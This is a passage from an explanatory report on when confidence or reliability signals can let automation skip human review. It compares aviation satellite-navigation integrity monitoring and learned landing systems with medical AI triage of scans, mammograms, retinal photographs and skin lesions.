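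- Assume that the model has the right form, or will approach the true probabilities as data accumulate. The promise is then only as good as the model, and avoiding that kind of trust was the attraction of conformal prediction.

StratCP takes the first route but uses only two groups, the patients it acts on and those it defers. Its 5% limit could hold exactly even if its calls for one ethnic group or one rare tumour were wrong far more often. The practical response is to decide which groups matter most and check each one. A later section covers how many cases that takes.

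### When the cases change

Everything so far assumes that new cases resemble the test cases. Bellotti and Zhao distinguish two ways this assumption can fail. With selection bias, the development data come from the wrong population from the start, as when a lender builds a credit score from data on older, mostly male cardholders and applies it to younger applicants, more of whom are women. With population drift, the data were representative at first, but the population has since changed.

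Even a simple change in how common a condition is can make high-confidence predictions much less reliable. Suppose software is perfectly calibrated at a hospital where 10% of head scans show a bleed, and it reports "no bleed" with 99% confidence. Another hospital installs it in a trauma unit where 30% of scans show a bleed, though the bleeds look the same in both places. The odds of a bleed before the scan is read rise from 1 in 9 to 3 in 7, almost four times higher, and the odds after it is read rise by the same factor. A "no bleed" report with 99% confidence is now correct only about 96.2% of the time. The software still ranks the cases in the same order and still reports 99%, but those reports are wrong nearly four times as often.

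The new hospital can correct the figures for this kind of shift with simple arithmetic if it knows its own rate of bleeds. Some versions of conformal prediction also reweight the calibration cases when the difference between the populations is known. A new scanner, patient group or disease variant is harder to correct for, because it can change what the images look like or what they mean, and nobody knows the correction factor. The ranking of cases by confidence may then fail too, as it did when Rabanser and Papernot increased the shift in their experiments.

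A small shift in the population can do only limited harm. If the probability of every event differs by at most 3 percentage points between the old and new populations, a 90% guarantee can't fall below 87%. That is tolerable for a method that already allows 10% errors, but the same shift could triple the error rate of a method that allows 1.5%, to 4.5%. High-stakes uses therefore need a far more stable population than ordinary uses do, and for complex inputs such as scans, the difference between populations is very hard to measure that precisely.

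Monitoring helps mostly with shifts that show in the inputs. Software can flag scans that look unlike the calibration data, but if familiar-looking scans start to correspond to different diagnoses, the change can be detected only by checking the true diagnoses. If a hospital stops reviewing high-confidence cases, it also stops collecting true diagnoses for them, unless it keeps sending a random sample to a doctor.

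## How does aviation use reliability signals to decide when automation may be used?

Airliners have carried a reliability signal since the 1990s. Along with each position, a satellite navigation receiver computes a bound on how far wrong that position could be, and the crew may rely on the position only while the bound is small enough for the phase of flight. On one common type of approach, the international standard allows a dangerous error to go without a warning about once in five million approaches. StratCP, the strongest medical method described so far, allowed one wrong call in twenty. Most of that difference comes from what engineers know about satellites before a flight, so how a receiver computes its bound shows how much of the method could carry over to learned systems.

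### How a receiver checks its satellites

A receiver times the radio signal from each satellite and converts the time into a distance. It has four unknowns, three for its position and one for the error in its own clock, so four satellites are enough for a fix. But with only four, almost any set of distances fits some position, so a false distance shifts the calculated position without revealing the error. Five or more distances generally agree on a position only if all of them are roughly right. Receivers use the extra measurements to look for faults, a method called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM).

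*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a receiver checks for faulty satellites. The receiver finds the position that best fits all the measured distances, then calculates how far each measured distance is from the one that position implies. It divides each difference by the usual noise in that measurement, squares the results and adds them up. If every satellite is healthy, the total follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per spare measurement. A total above a set threshold therefore suggests a fault, and the receiver either drops the faulty satellite or discards the whole set of measurements.

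The test can miss a fault because the best fit absorbs part of it. Suppose a satellite's clock jumps and makes its distance 50 m too long. The fitted position shifts to accommodate some of the 50 m, and only the rest shows up as disagreement. How the error divides depends on where the satellites are in the sky, and in a bad geometry most of it goes into the position. The receiver therefore also computes a protection level, which bounds the position error even if a fault has slipped past the test. For height, the formula is

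protection level = g × λ + k × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the height error caused by ordinary noise, and k is the number of standard deviations that makes a larger error as rare as the standard requires. λ is the disagreement caused by a fault whose chance of escaping the test is the highest permitted. g is the height error, in metres, per unit of disagreement for the satellite whose failure would do the most harm. All of these follow from the satellites' positions, the expected noise, the assumed fault rates and the permitted risk, so they can be calculated without knowing the receiver's true position.

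### Comparing the bound with the alert limit

EGNOS's *Protection level*, from the European service that corrects GPS signals, defines the horizontal protection level as the radius of a circle around the true position that should contain the indicated one. The receiver compares this radius, and the matching figure for height, with alert limits, the largest errors that are tolerable in the current phase of flight. Navipedia, the European Space Agency's encyclopedia of satellite navigation, lists limits set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), including these:

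| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, widest limit | 7.4 km | none | 5 minutes | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| En route near an airport | 1.9 km | none | 15 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| Approach without height guidance | 560 m | none | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| APV-I approach | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |
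| APV-II approach | 40 m | 20 m | 6 seconds | 2 in 10 million per approach |

An approach procedure with vertical guidance (APV) leads the aircraft down a sloping path much as a precision approach does, although ICAO traditionally reserves the term "precision approach" for the more demanding categories. The same receiver is used in every row, and only the limit changes. The threshold rule would suggest this, because an error of 200 m is harmless over the ocean but can be fatal just above a hillside.

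Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines integrity as the trust that users can place in the correctness of the information, including the system's ability to warn them in time. Inside GNSS's *Working Papers* defines integrity risk as the probability that the error exceeds the limit and no alert reaches the user within the permitted time, called the time to alert. Continuity is the probability that a service working at the start of an operation keeps working until the end. Availability is the share of time that crews can use the service, which corresponds to coverage in a selective system. For APV-I, ICAO allows a continuity failure probability of 8 in a million in any 15 seconds and asks for availability between 99% and 99.999%.

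These requirements trade off against each other. A more sensitive fault test protects integrity, but its false alarms interrupt approaches and reduce continuity. A more cautious bound will exceed the alert limit more often, which reduces availability.

This example uses invented values to show the comparison for an APV-I approach, ignoring the horizontal direction. Half of the permitted risk goes to ordinary noise and half to undetected faults, the same division that Bruvik and colleagues use. For noise, a risk of 1 in 10 million makes k about 5.33, so with σ at 3 m, noise contributes 16 m. For faults, suppose that some satellite fails in one approach in 10,000. The test may then miss one fault in 1,000 and stay within the same risk of 1 in 10 million. If λ is 8 and g is 2.5 m, faults contribute 20 m. The protection level is therefore 36 m, which is below the 50 m limit, so the crew may fly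 the approach.

Then a ridge blocks one of the satellites. The geometry worsens, σ rises to 3.5 m and g to 4.5 m, and the protection level becomes 36 + 19 = 55 m. The receiver declares its height guidance unavailable because it can no longer rule out a large error. The actual error may be 4 m both before and after the satellite is blocked, but nobody on board can tell.

Crews follow set procedures rather than anyone's judgement of the number, and they normally see only whether the guidance is usable. If it fails before the final descent, they stop using it and either switch to other instruments or fly a less demanding approach, which keeps them higher until they can see the runway. If it fails during the final descent and they cannot see the runway, they climb away. Crews can often anticipate the problem because satellites follow known orbits, so a computer can predict before departure when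 the satellite geometry at the destination will be poor. Users of most AI systems cannot find out hours ahead which cases the system will decline.

### When the error is larger than its bound

Engineers check protection levels with a chart that has the actual error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. They can draw it only where they know the true position, for instance from an antenna at a surveyed point. A diagonal line marks where the two values are equal. The protection level is meant to bound the error, so it held at points above the diagonal and failed at points below it. A horizontal line marks the alert limit, and the system was available only at points below that line. The following examples use a vertical alert limit of 50 m.

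| Actual error | Protection level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 36 m | The crew use the guidance safely |
| 8 m | 55 m | Unavailable, though the position was good |
| 60 m | 70 m | Unavailable, and rightly so |
| 42 m | 36 m | Misleading, but still within the alert limit |
| 60 m | 36 m | Hazardously misleading |

The error is 60 m in two of these rows, but only the crew with the 36 m bound are in danger, because they see no warning and continue down through cloud, 60 m from the position their instruments show. The crew with the 70 m bound stop using the guidance and lose some time and fuel. The inflated signal in the first section's example was dangerous in the same way as the 36 m bound.

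Sources differ on which errors count as hazardous. Navipedia calls an event hazardous only if the error exceeds the alert limit, as in the last row. A National Academies account of lessons from WAAS, the US system that corrects GPS signals, applies the term to any error larger than the protection level. The stricter definition makes sense for engineers, because any breach means the model behind the bound has a fault, and the same fault may cause a larger error on another day. If a bound should fail once in ten million readings, a chart with one reading per second should show a point below the diagonal about once in four months, so seeing one in a single afternoon is good reason to suspect the model.

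### Automatic landing

Aircraft that land automatically in fog run similar checks on their own equipment. The autopilot usually follows radio beams from the runway, and separate channels compute the same steering commands so that the system can detect a channel whose result differs. The system also monitors the height readings from its radio altimeters, the beam signals and the aircraft's distance from the centre of the beams.

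How the crew respond to a failure depends on the aircraft's height. Manufacturers set an alert height, commonly 100 or 200 feet above the runway. If a failure above it removes the backup needed to land in the lowest visibility, the crew abandon the landing and climb (a "go-around"), unless conditions allow a landing to a less demanding standard. Below the alert height, systems designed for the worst visibility can finish the landing after a single failure, so the crew continue the automatic landing. They must still go around if the system warns that it cannot land safely or the aircraft strays too far from the beams, unless they can see well enough to land by hand. Where the procedure has a decision height, they also go around if they cannot see the required lights when they reach it.

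It therefore becomes riskier for the automation to abstain as the aircraft nears the ground, so designers add more redundancy instead of more warnings. For satellite-guided landings in the lowest visibility category, ICAO adds performance requirements to those in its general table.

### How far the analogy carries

Researchers at Stanford University and Airbus's research arm A³ have tested the analogy directly by trying to apply the satellite method to a neural network. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to find points such as runway corners in a camera image and to estimate an uncertainty for each. A second program then calculates the aircraft's position from those points.

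To catch failures, the system takes the estimated position, computes where the runway's corners should appear from there, and compares them with the points that the network found. It rejects the points if they do not fit the runway's shape. The system does not rely on the stated uncertainties for this check, since these can be far too small on unfamiliar images. The runway's known shape makes the check possible, as spare satellites do for a satellite navigation receiver.

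Bruvik and colleagues added protection levels a year later and tested them in simulation. The four corners of a runway give eight numbers, two for each corner. Calculating the aircraft's position and orientation takes six, which leaves two for checking. At 1 km from the runway, with an error of about one pixel in each number, the bound on the distance along the approach path exceeded 400 m. With 30 points along the runway's edges, it fell below 26 m. At 2 km, the four-corner bound shrank from over 700 m to under 140 m when another sensor supplied the aircraft's orientation. Redundancy therefore tightens the bound for a learned system, as it does for satellites.

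The fault rates are the weak point. Decades of monitoring show how often satellites fail, but Bruvik and colleagues note that no comparable record exists for networks that locate points in images. They assume that each point fails once in 10,000 images, independently of the others, and leave measuring the real rate to later work. In the satellite example above, if faults occurred in one approach in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the risk from undetected faults could be a hundred times the permitted level, and the receiver would still display 36 m.

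The assumption that corners fail independently matters even more. On the assumed figures, at least one corner fails in about 4 images in 10,000, and if failures are independent, two fail together in only about 6 in 100 million. But one network estimates all the corners from the same image. If one failure in ten has a cause that also affects another corner, such as glare on the lens, double failures rise to 4 in 100,000. That exceeds the simulation's whole allowance for dangerous errors, 1 in 100,000, which was already fifty times the APV-I figure. Not every double failure would mislead the crew badly, but four corners are too few to detect one, so the method could no longer bound those that did.

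The worst case is a set of errors that are consistent with each other. If the network shifts all four corners so that they match the runway as seen from somewhere else, the disagreement is zero even though the position is wrong. Bruvik and colleagues point out that without assumptions about which faults can occur, the protection level is infinite. The same obstacle prevents a useful 90% guarantee for every patient. Aviation overcomes it by assuming a model of the faults, and trusts that model because the physics is well understood and the record is long.

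Aviation usually requires the risk to stay within its limit even when the worst credible conditions are assumed to be present. This is a stronger guarantee than that of conformal prediction, which holds only on average. *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users* (Pullen, Walter and Enge, 2011) argued that road and marine users do not need this much caution and would get smaller bounds and better availability without it. The same might be true of many uses of AI. A hospital could accept an average guarantee for routine sorting of scans, but should not then describe it as an aviation standard.

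Satellite navigation did not start out with complete fault models, either. The National Academies' account of WAAS ranks threat models, the descriptions of events that could harm a user, as the most important lesson and the element most lacking at first. The list of threats is also never final. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* describes how an attacker could forge the correction messages and cause large, unbounded errors without overpowering any genuine signal. Long monitoring may one day give some learned systems fault models good enough to support real protection levels. The networks would also have to stay fixed long enough for the monitoring record to still apply to them, because a satellite's failure modes, unlike a network's, do not change with each software release.

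The method suits some AI outputs much better than others. It requires either more separate measurements than are needed to determine the answer, or a known rule that the answer must satisfy. For example, software can recompute a drug dose from the patient's weight or run a program against tests. There is no known rule of this kind for checking a diagnosis from a head scan. Extra networks are a poor substitute for extra satellites because networks can share errors, as Fang and colleagues' study showed. An alert limit also makes sense only if small errors are safe, which is true of an aircraft's position but not of a missed bleed.

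Aviation also has a safe way to abstain. An aircraft that breaks off an approach has reserve fuel, a published path to climb along and usually another airport to divert to. Other fields often lack such a fallback. An automated car, for example, may have to hand control back to an inattentive driver while it is moving.

### What the aviation authorities ask of learned systems

Neither of the two leading authorities has yet turned this into a numerical standard for machine learning. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) treats systems that learn their behaviour as a new challenge, and the FAA's *Technical Discipline* says that traditional design assurance cannot establish their safety. In its slides (FAA, 2024), the agency distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps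 changing, and favours small steps under existing regulation wherever possible.

For learned systems, the roadmap, as quoted by Unmanned Airspace, recommends using data from service to detect deficiencies quickly and decide how urgently to correct them. A system that keeps learning must have safety assurance built into its operating environment or into the learning process itself. Data from service show how a version performs across many flights, so they could supply the missing fault rates, but they do not warn a crew about individual outputs. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence.

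Europe's guidance is much closer to the satellite model. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to build systems that indicate how confident they are in their output, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty, and that monitor whether this confidence stays within a specified level. The systems should also check that the range and distribution of their inputs stay within the operating limits for which the developer has shown their performance.

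Under the paper's objectives, training and instructions should also include procedures for handling the results of both monitors, and users should learn of unsafe conditions in time to act. The system should record the monitoring results so that investigators can examine them later. These objectives give a learned system rough counterparts to the protection level, the alert limit and the missed approach, but they set no figures like "2 in 10 million per approach" or "10 seconds". A developer has to propose and defend those figures, and the paper describes itself as not yet definitive or detailed guidance.

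Defining the operating limits is also hard, especially for a camera, which has to handle every kind of weather, lighting and runway marking, whereas a satellite receiver's conditions fit in a short list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system's operation into limits for its neural networks.

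In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its guidance, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's reading of the opening chapters, either a person would step in only when the system raised an alert, or an independent system would do the monitoring. If so, an error that raised no alert would go unnoticed, and the integrity of the signal would matter as much as it does in a receiver.

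Binding rules are also under way. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act, and AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. A company that used a confidence signal to drop human review would therefore have to produce more evidence about the tool than before.

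## Where does medicine already let a threshold replace human review?

Medicine dropped human review for some machine outputs decades ago, and regulators have recently allowed the same for X-rays and skin cancer. The decision to skip review usually depends on a cruder signal than the ones aviation uses: a list of checks, a limit on image quality, or a cut-off on a score that nobody has shown to be a calibrated probability. The existing schemes therefore give some idea of how far automation can go without good reliability estimates, and how much it would gain from better ones.

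### Laboratory results and cervical smears

Hospital laboratories let software release some test results without human review, a practice called autoverification. When an analyser measures the potassium in a blood sample, for example, the software sends the result straight to the doctor if it passes every check, and otherwise holds it for a laboratory scientist. The software typically checks that the analyser raised no alarm, that recent control samples gave the right readings, that the sample is sound, that the result lies within set limits, and that it hasn't changed implausibly since the patient's last test. The share released this way depends on the test and on how strict the limits are, but laboratories commonly release more than half of their results without review, and some release over 90%.

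Each check targets a known type of error. Red blood cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so if a rough blood draw bursts some of them, the potassium reading is too high. The analyser detects the burst cells from the red colour of the fluid, and the software holds the result. The software also holds a kidney reading that has doubled overnight, because the tube may belong to another patient. But if two patients with ordinary values have their tubes swapped, both results pass, just as mutually consistent errors pass a satellite receiver's test.

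None of these checks estimates the probability that a result is right. A calibrated estimate would let laboratories release more results without review for some patients. For example, someone on dialysis has correct kidney readings far outside the normal range every week, and a fixed limit can hold every one for review. But laboratories hold other results because of what they mean for the patient. A potassium level high enough to stop the heart needs a phone call, however certain the laboratory is of the figure. Accreditation rules, such as those of the College of American Pathologists, also require laboratories to test the release rules before using them and to be able to suspend them quickly.

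Cervical smears came next, in 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a machine called AutoPap for the first reading of smear slides. The machine scored each slide for signs of abnormal cells. The laboratory could then file the lowest-scoring slides, up to 25% of those the machine had successfully processed, without human review. People read the rest, and the machine also had to pick at least 15% of slides for a second human check.

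The 25% limit caps the share of slides filed without human review, but it doesn't directly limit errors. A laboratory with unusually healthy patients could probably have filed more slides at the same risk, and one with many sick patients should perhaps have filed fewer. A trustworthy probability for each slide would have let both adjust. MAVARIC, an English trial of a later version of the system, found that machine-assisted reading detected about 8% fewer serious abnormalities than reading by people alone. Most of the loss came from slides that people read with the machine directing their attention, while the category of slides that nobody looked at proved very reliable.

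### Photographs of the eye

Diabetes can damage the retina without causing symptoms, so patients need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that reads retinal photographs in a family doctor's office and gives a result without a specialist. Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening software, calls it the first autonomous AI in diagnostic imaging. The result is either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in 12 months.

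Before giving either result, the software checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they are not, it prompts the operator to retake them. If that fails, it returns no result and the patient goes to a specialist. In the trial that Michael Abràmoff and colleagues ran for the authorisation, about 96% of patients had usable photographs. Because this check covers only image quality, the software still gives a firm answer when a sharp photograph shows a borderline case.

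Of the trial's 819 patients with full results, 198 had more than mild disease, and IDx-DR found 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. It therefore gave 581 "come back in a year" results, of which 25, or 4.3%, were wrong. That is far above the 1.5% allowed in the earlier invented example, but the relevant comparison here is with no examination, not with a careful reviewer. The FDA noted at the time that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, and without an examination every case goes undetected. The disease also usually advances slowly, so next year's photograph may catch what this year's missed.

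More accurate uncertainty estimates would not help the 4% of patients with unusable photographs, who need better pictures. The estimates could help with the 581 cleared patients if they distinguished the 25 who were wrongly cleared from the rest well enough that only a small group had to be sent to a specialist.

### Mammograms

In Europe, two radiologists usually read every screening mammogram, though Vara estimates that around 97% are normal (The Next Web, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). Several trials have used an AI score to decide how many people read each mammogram.

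The largest randomised trial is MASAI, in Sweden, which assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with an AI system called Transpara. The system scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The manufacturer sets the scale so that roughly a tenth of screening examinations receive each score, so a 10 places an examination among the most suspicious tenth but does not give a probability of cancer. Sending exactly a tenth to two readers would cut the number of readings per 100 examinations from 200 to 110, or by 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual cut of 44%.

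The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear after a normal result and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 women) and 1.76 without it (93 women). The trial set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than the rate without it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly succeeded, but the 12% reduction it observed could be due to chance. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same in both groups.

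A radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports dropping the second reader but not the first. The AI system, Transpara, also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. These marks probably account for much of the increase in cancers detected, since removing a second reader would not itself increase detection.

A Spanish study went further with the same version of the software. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues in Córdoba compared two procedures on the mammograms of 31,301 women (Allegretto, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*). The first was ordinary double reading. In the second, no radiologist read the examinations that Transpara rated low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second procedure cut workload by 63.6%, raised the number of cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and raised the share of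 women called back for more tests from 4.8% to 5.5%.

ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that the AI procedure missed 11 cancers and ordinary reading missed 54. In 10 of those 11 cases, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer. The difference of 43 is larger than the roughly 31 women implied by the detection rates, so the two comparisons probably count cancers differently. A cancer that both procedures missed would show up only in later follow-up. ScreenPoint Medical adds that this use falls outside the product's current European certificate. Going from one reader to none required a different rule for acting on the scores, but no new version of the software.

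### Choosing where to cut

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, examined how many mammograms could acceptably go unread by radiologists. They used 114,229 past mammograms from one centre in California and an open-source model called Mirai. Because they knew what the radiologists had decided and which women developed cancer within a year, they could count what would have happened at any cut-off. Their results for two cut-offs were as follows.

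| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms cleared unread | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of those, cancers the radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Needless recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The third row matters more than the second because it counts only the machine's misses that reviewers did not also make. The threshold rule weighs this difference in error rates against the burden of a review. At the lower cut-off, the centre would miss one more cancer for every 1,371 readings it saved, and at the higher one, one for every 604. That second average understates the harm of raising the cut-off, because moving from the lower to the higher clears another 44,093 mammograms and misses another 111 cancers, or one for every 397. If missing a cancer is as bad as having to do 1,000 readings, the centre should adopt the lower cut-off but not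 the higher one, leaving aside the benefit of fewer needless recalls.

Bernstein and colleagues also consider whether radiologists would do better when reading a smaller set of images with a higher proportion of cancers. If radiologists caught 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in that set, the lower cut-off would not increase the total number of missed cancers. Bernstein and colleagues give the 30% only as an illustration, and nobody knows the true figure.

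A hospital that chooses its cut-off this way needs scores that rank cases well and enough past cases to count the errors, but the scores do not need to be calibrated.

That holds only while a given score keeps indicating the same risk. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers set a cut-off for Google's mammography system using 2016 data, then ran the system at two London screening services in 2023 without letting it affect any woman's care. It recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers moved the cut-off, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The system still ranked the mammograms as well as before, and only the cut-off no longer fit, so this was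 a failure of calibration under distribution shift.

The researchers noticed quickly because recalls are common and visible within days. A shift towards clearing too many women would be much harder to see, since the missed cancers might take years to appear. Updates can also change what a score means. In the Norwegian data used by *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older version to 87.1%. A rule such as "two readers for a 10" can therefore select different women after an update, even if the rule stays the same.

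In September 2026 Vara announced a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, which it describes as the first of its kind for breast screening. A radiologist still reads every other examination. The certificate depends on a monitoring system that sets the cut-off for each site and tracks changes in equipment and daily results. If these go outside their limits, radiologists at that site return to reading every mammogram. The system resembles the satellite receiver that flags its guidance as unavailable, except that it monitors a whole clinic. It can therefore detect the kind of shift that Kelly and colleagues saw, but not a single unusual mammogram.

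As evidence, Vara cites *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 461,818 women. Radiologists still read the mammograms in that study, so it did not directly test what happens when nobody does. Vara's announcement also doesn't give the share of mammograms the software will clear or the number of missed cancers the certificate allows. An English trial may provide better evidence on British practice, though it is testing AI assistance in general. It is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

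Some women's examinations never receive an AI score, and better confidence estimates would not help with those. In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the system did not read 10.4% of the examinations it received because they met its exclusion criteria. Another 4,992 women's images never reached the system because old software logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity.

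### Chest X-rays and the choice of denominator

A chest X-ray can show dozens of different problems, so it is harder to call normal than a mammogram, which is checked only for cancer. ChestLink, made by Oxipit, has been certified in Europe since March 2022 to issue normal reports without a radiologist. It sorts X-rays into "high-confidence normal" and everything else, which people read.

According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, Louis Plesner of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues tested ChestLink on films from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 429 of the films normal, and ChestLink cleared 120 of those, or 28%. Those 120 were 7.8% of all the films, and the share was 11.6% among outpatients, who are healthier. The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal films, and Plesner said the team could not find one on which it had made a major mistake.

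The 99.1% means that ChestLink cleared about 10 of the 1,100 abnormal films. It therefore cleared about 130 films in all, and about one in 13 of them was abnormal. Few people would guess that rate from "99.1%", though it may be tolerable if Plesner is right that none of the misses was a major mistake.

The same point holds for serious errors in a much larger study. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system for a year at five hospital sites of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The trial was silent, meaning that the software's results did not affect care. The software called 12,422 of 63,083 films normal. Where the radiologist's report disagreed, experts looked again and found 31 clinically significant misses. The published miss rate is 0.05%, which is 31 divided by all 63,083 films.

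A hospital deciding whether to automate should calculate the rate of significant misses among only the 12,422 films that the software cleared, since these are the ones nobody would read. A radiologist would read the other 50,661 with or without automation, so they aren't evidence of how safe it is to leave a film unread. The rate among the cleared films is 0.25%. The published rate of 0.05% would have been the same if the software had cleared only 31 films and been wrong about every one.

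The choice of figure can reverse a decision. With the earlier invented costs of 20,000 for a miss and 10 for a review, and a radiologist who never errs, automation is better than review if fewer than 0.05% of the cleared films hide a significant problem. The figure for all films is just below that limit, but the correct figure, for cleared films only, is five times the limit. Radiologists do err, though, and if they would miss significant findings on more than 0.2% of the cleared films, automation is better even at the correct figure.

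Storey and colleagues' data cannot settle whether they would. As in the Würzburg study of head scans, nobody rechecked the cases that the software and the radiologist both called normal. The true miss rate among the cleared films is probably somewhat above 0.25%, and the radiologists' own miss rate on those films is unknown.

The error rate among cleared cases is the overall rate of such errors divided by coverage, so the two figures differ most when the machine clears few cases. The following table applies this to the studies above.

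| Study | Missed cases | Share of all cases | Share of cleared cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR trial | 25 | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, cut-off 0.20 | 223 | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, cut-off 0.05 | 49 | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| Storey and colleagues | 31 | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| ChestLink, any abnormality | about 10 | 0.7% | about 8% |

The rows count different things, from a small scar on a lung to a cancer, so they can't be used to rank the systems. A health service can still use the share of all cases to estimate how many missed cases to expect in total. The NHS performed more than 8 million chest X-rays in a year, according to figures that AuntMinnie quotes. If it left a fifth of them unread and missed significant findings in 0.05% of all X-rays, it could expect about 4,000 significant misses a year.

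Many studies use another denominator, the number of people who have the disease. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which a triage rule could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. This figure measures how well the rule finds cancer, but a woman whose mammogram nobody reads wants to know how likely she is to have cancer. That chance is a tiny fraction of 2.7% in a population where cancer is rare, though it could be higher in a clinic where many patients have the disease.

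Makers and researchers set the cut-off in different ways. In a second Danish study, described in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Plesner's team adapted a commercial tool that gives separate scores for 85 kinds of finding. The vendor rescaled the scores, and the highest one became the X-ray's "probability" of being abnormal. The team chose cut-offs by the share of abnormal X-rays that the tool would catch. They did not treat the highest score as a calibrated probability, and it isn't one.

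The trade-off is steep. Of 1,961 films, 730 were unremarkable. With a cut-off that caught 98% of the remarkable films, the tool correctly cleared 52.7% of the unremarkable ones, but the figures imply that about one cleared film in 16 had a remarkable finding. With a cut-off that caught 99.9%, the tool correctly cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable films, and about one cleared film in 180 had a remarkable finding. A score that sorted the films better might let a hospital clear half of its unremarkable films at the error rate it now gets when clearing a quarter.

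The tool missed critical findings less often than the original radiology reports did, but its mistakes were on average more severe. Plesner suggests this is because radiologists know why the patient came in, while the tool lacks that information, and concludes that the tool has to miss fewer findings than they do.

Hospitals can also use a "normal" result to delay human review rather than skip it. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* describes a pilot at a public clinic in Singapore where family doctors could act at once on films that the AI called normal, and a radiologist reported on them by the next day. Films that it called abnormal went to a radiologist the same day. Storey and colleagues likewise suggest only that hospitals could give the normal films lower priority, and UK rules in any case require a human to evaluate X-rays. An error then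 delays the review by a day or a few weeks instead of going unnoticed, so a much less reliable signal is good enough.

### Skin lesions

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, has the widest licence to act without human review. A nurse or photographer uses a smartphone with a special lens to take a close-up of a suspicious mole, and the software classifies the mole as one of several types, from melanoma to harmless. If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM assigns it to the most serious. Patients with a harmless result leave the urgent cancer pathway with advice on what to watch for. A dermatologist reviews all other cases.

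European regulators have certified DERM, an AI system for detecting skin cancer, as a Class III medical device, the highest-risk category. According to Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system*, this makes it the first AI legally allowed to make clinical decisions about skin cancer without oversight. The company reports that DERM is 99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists.

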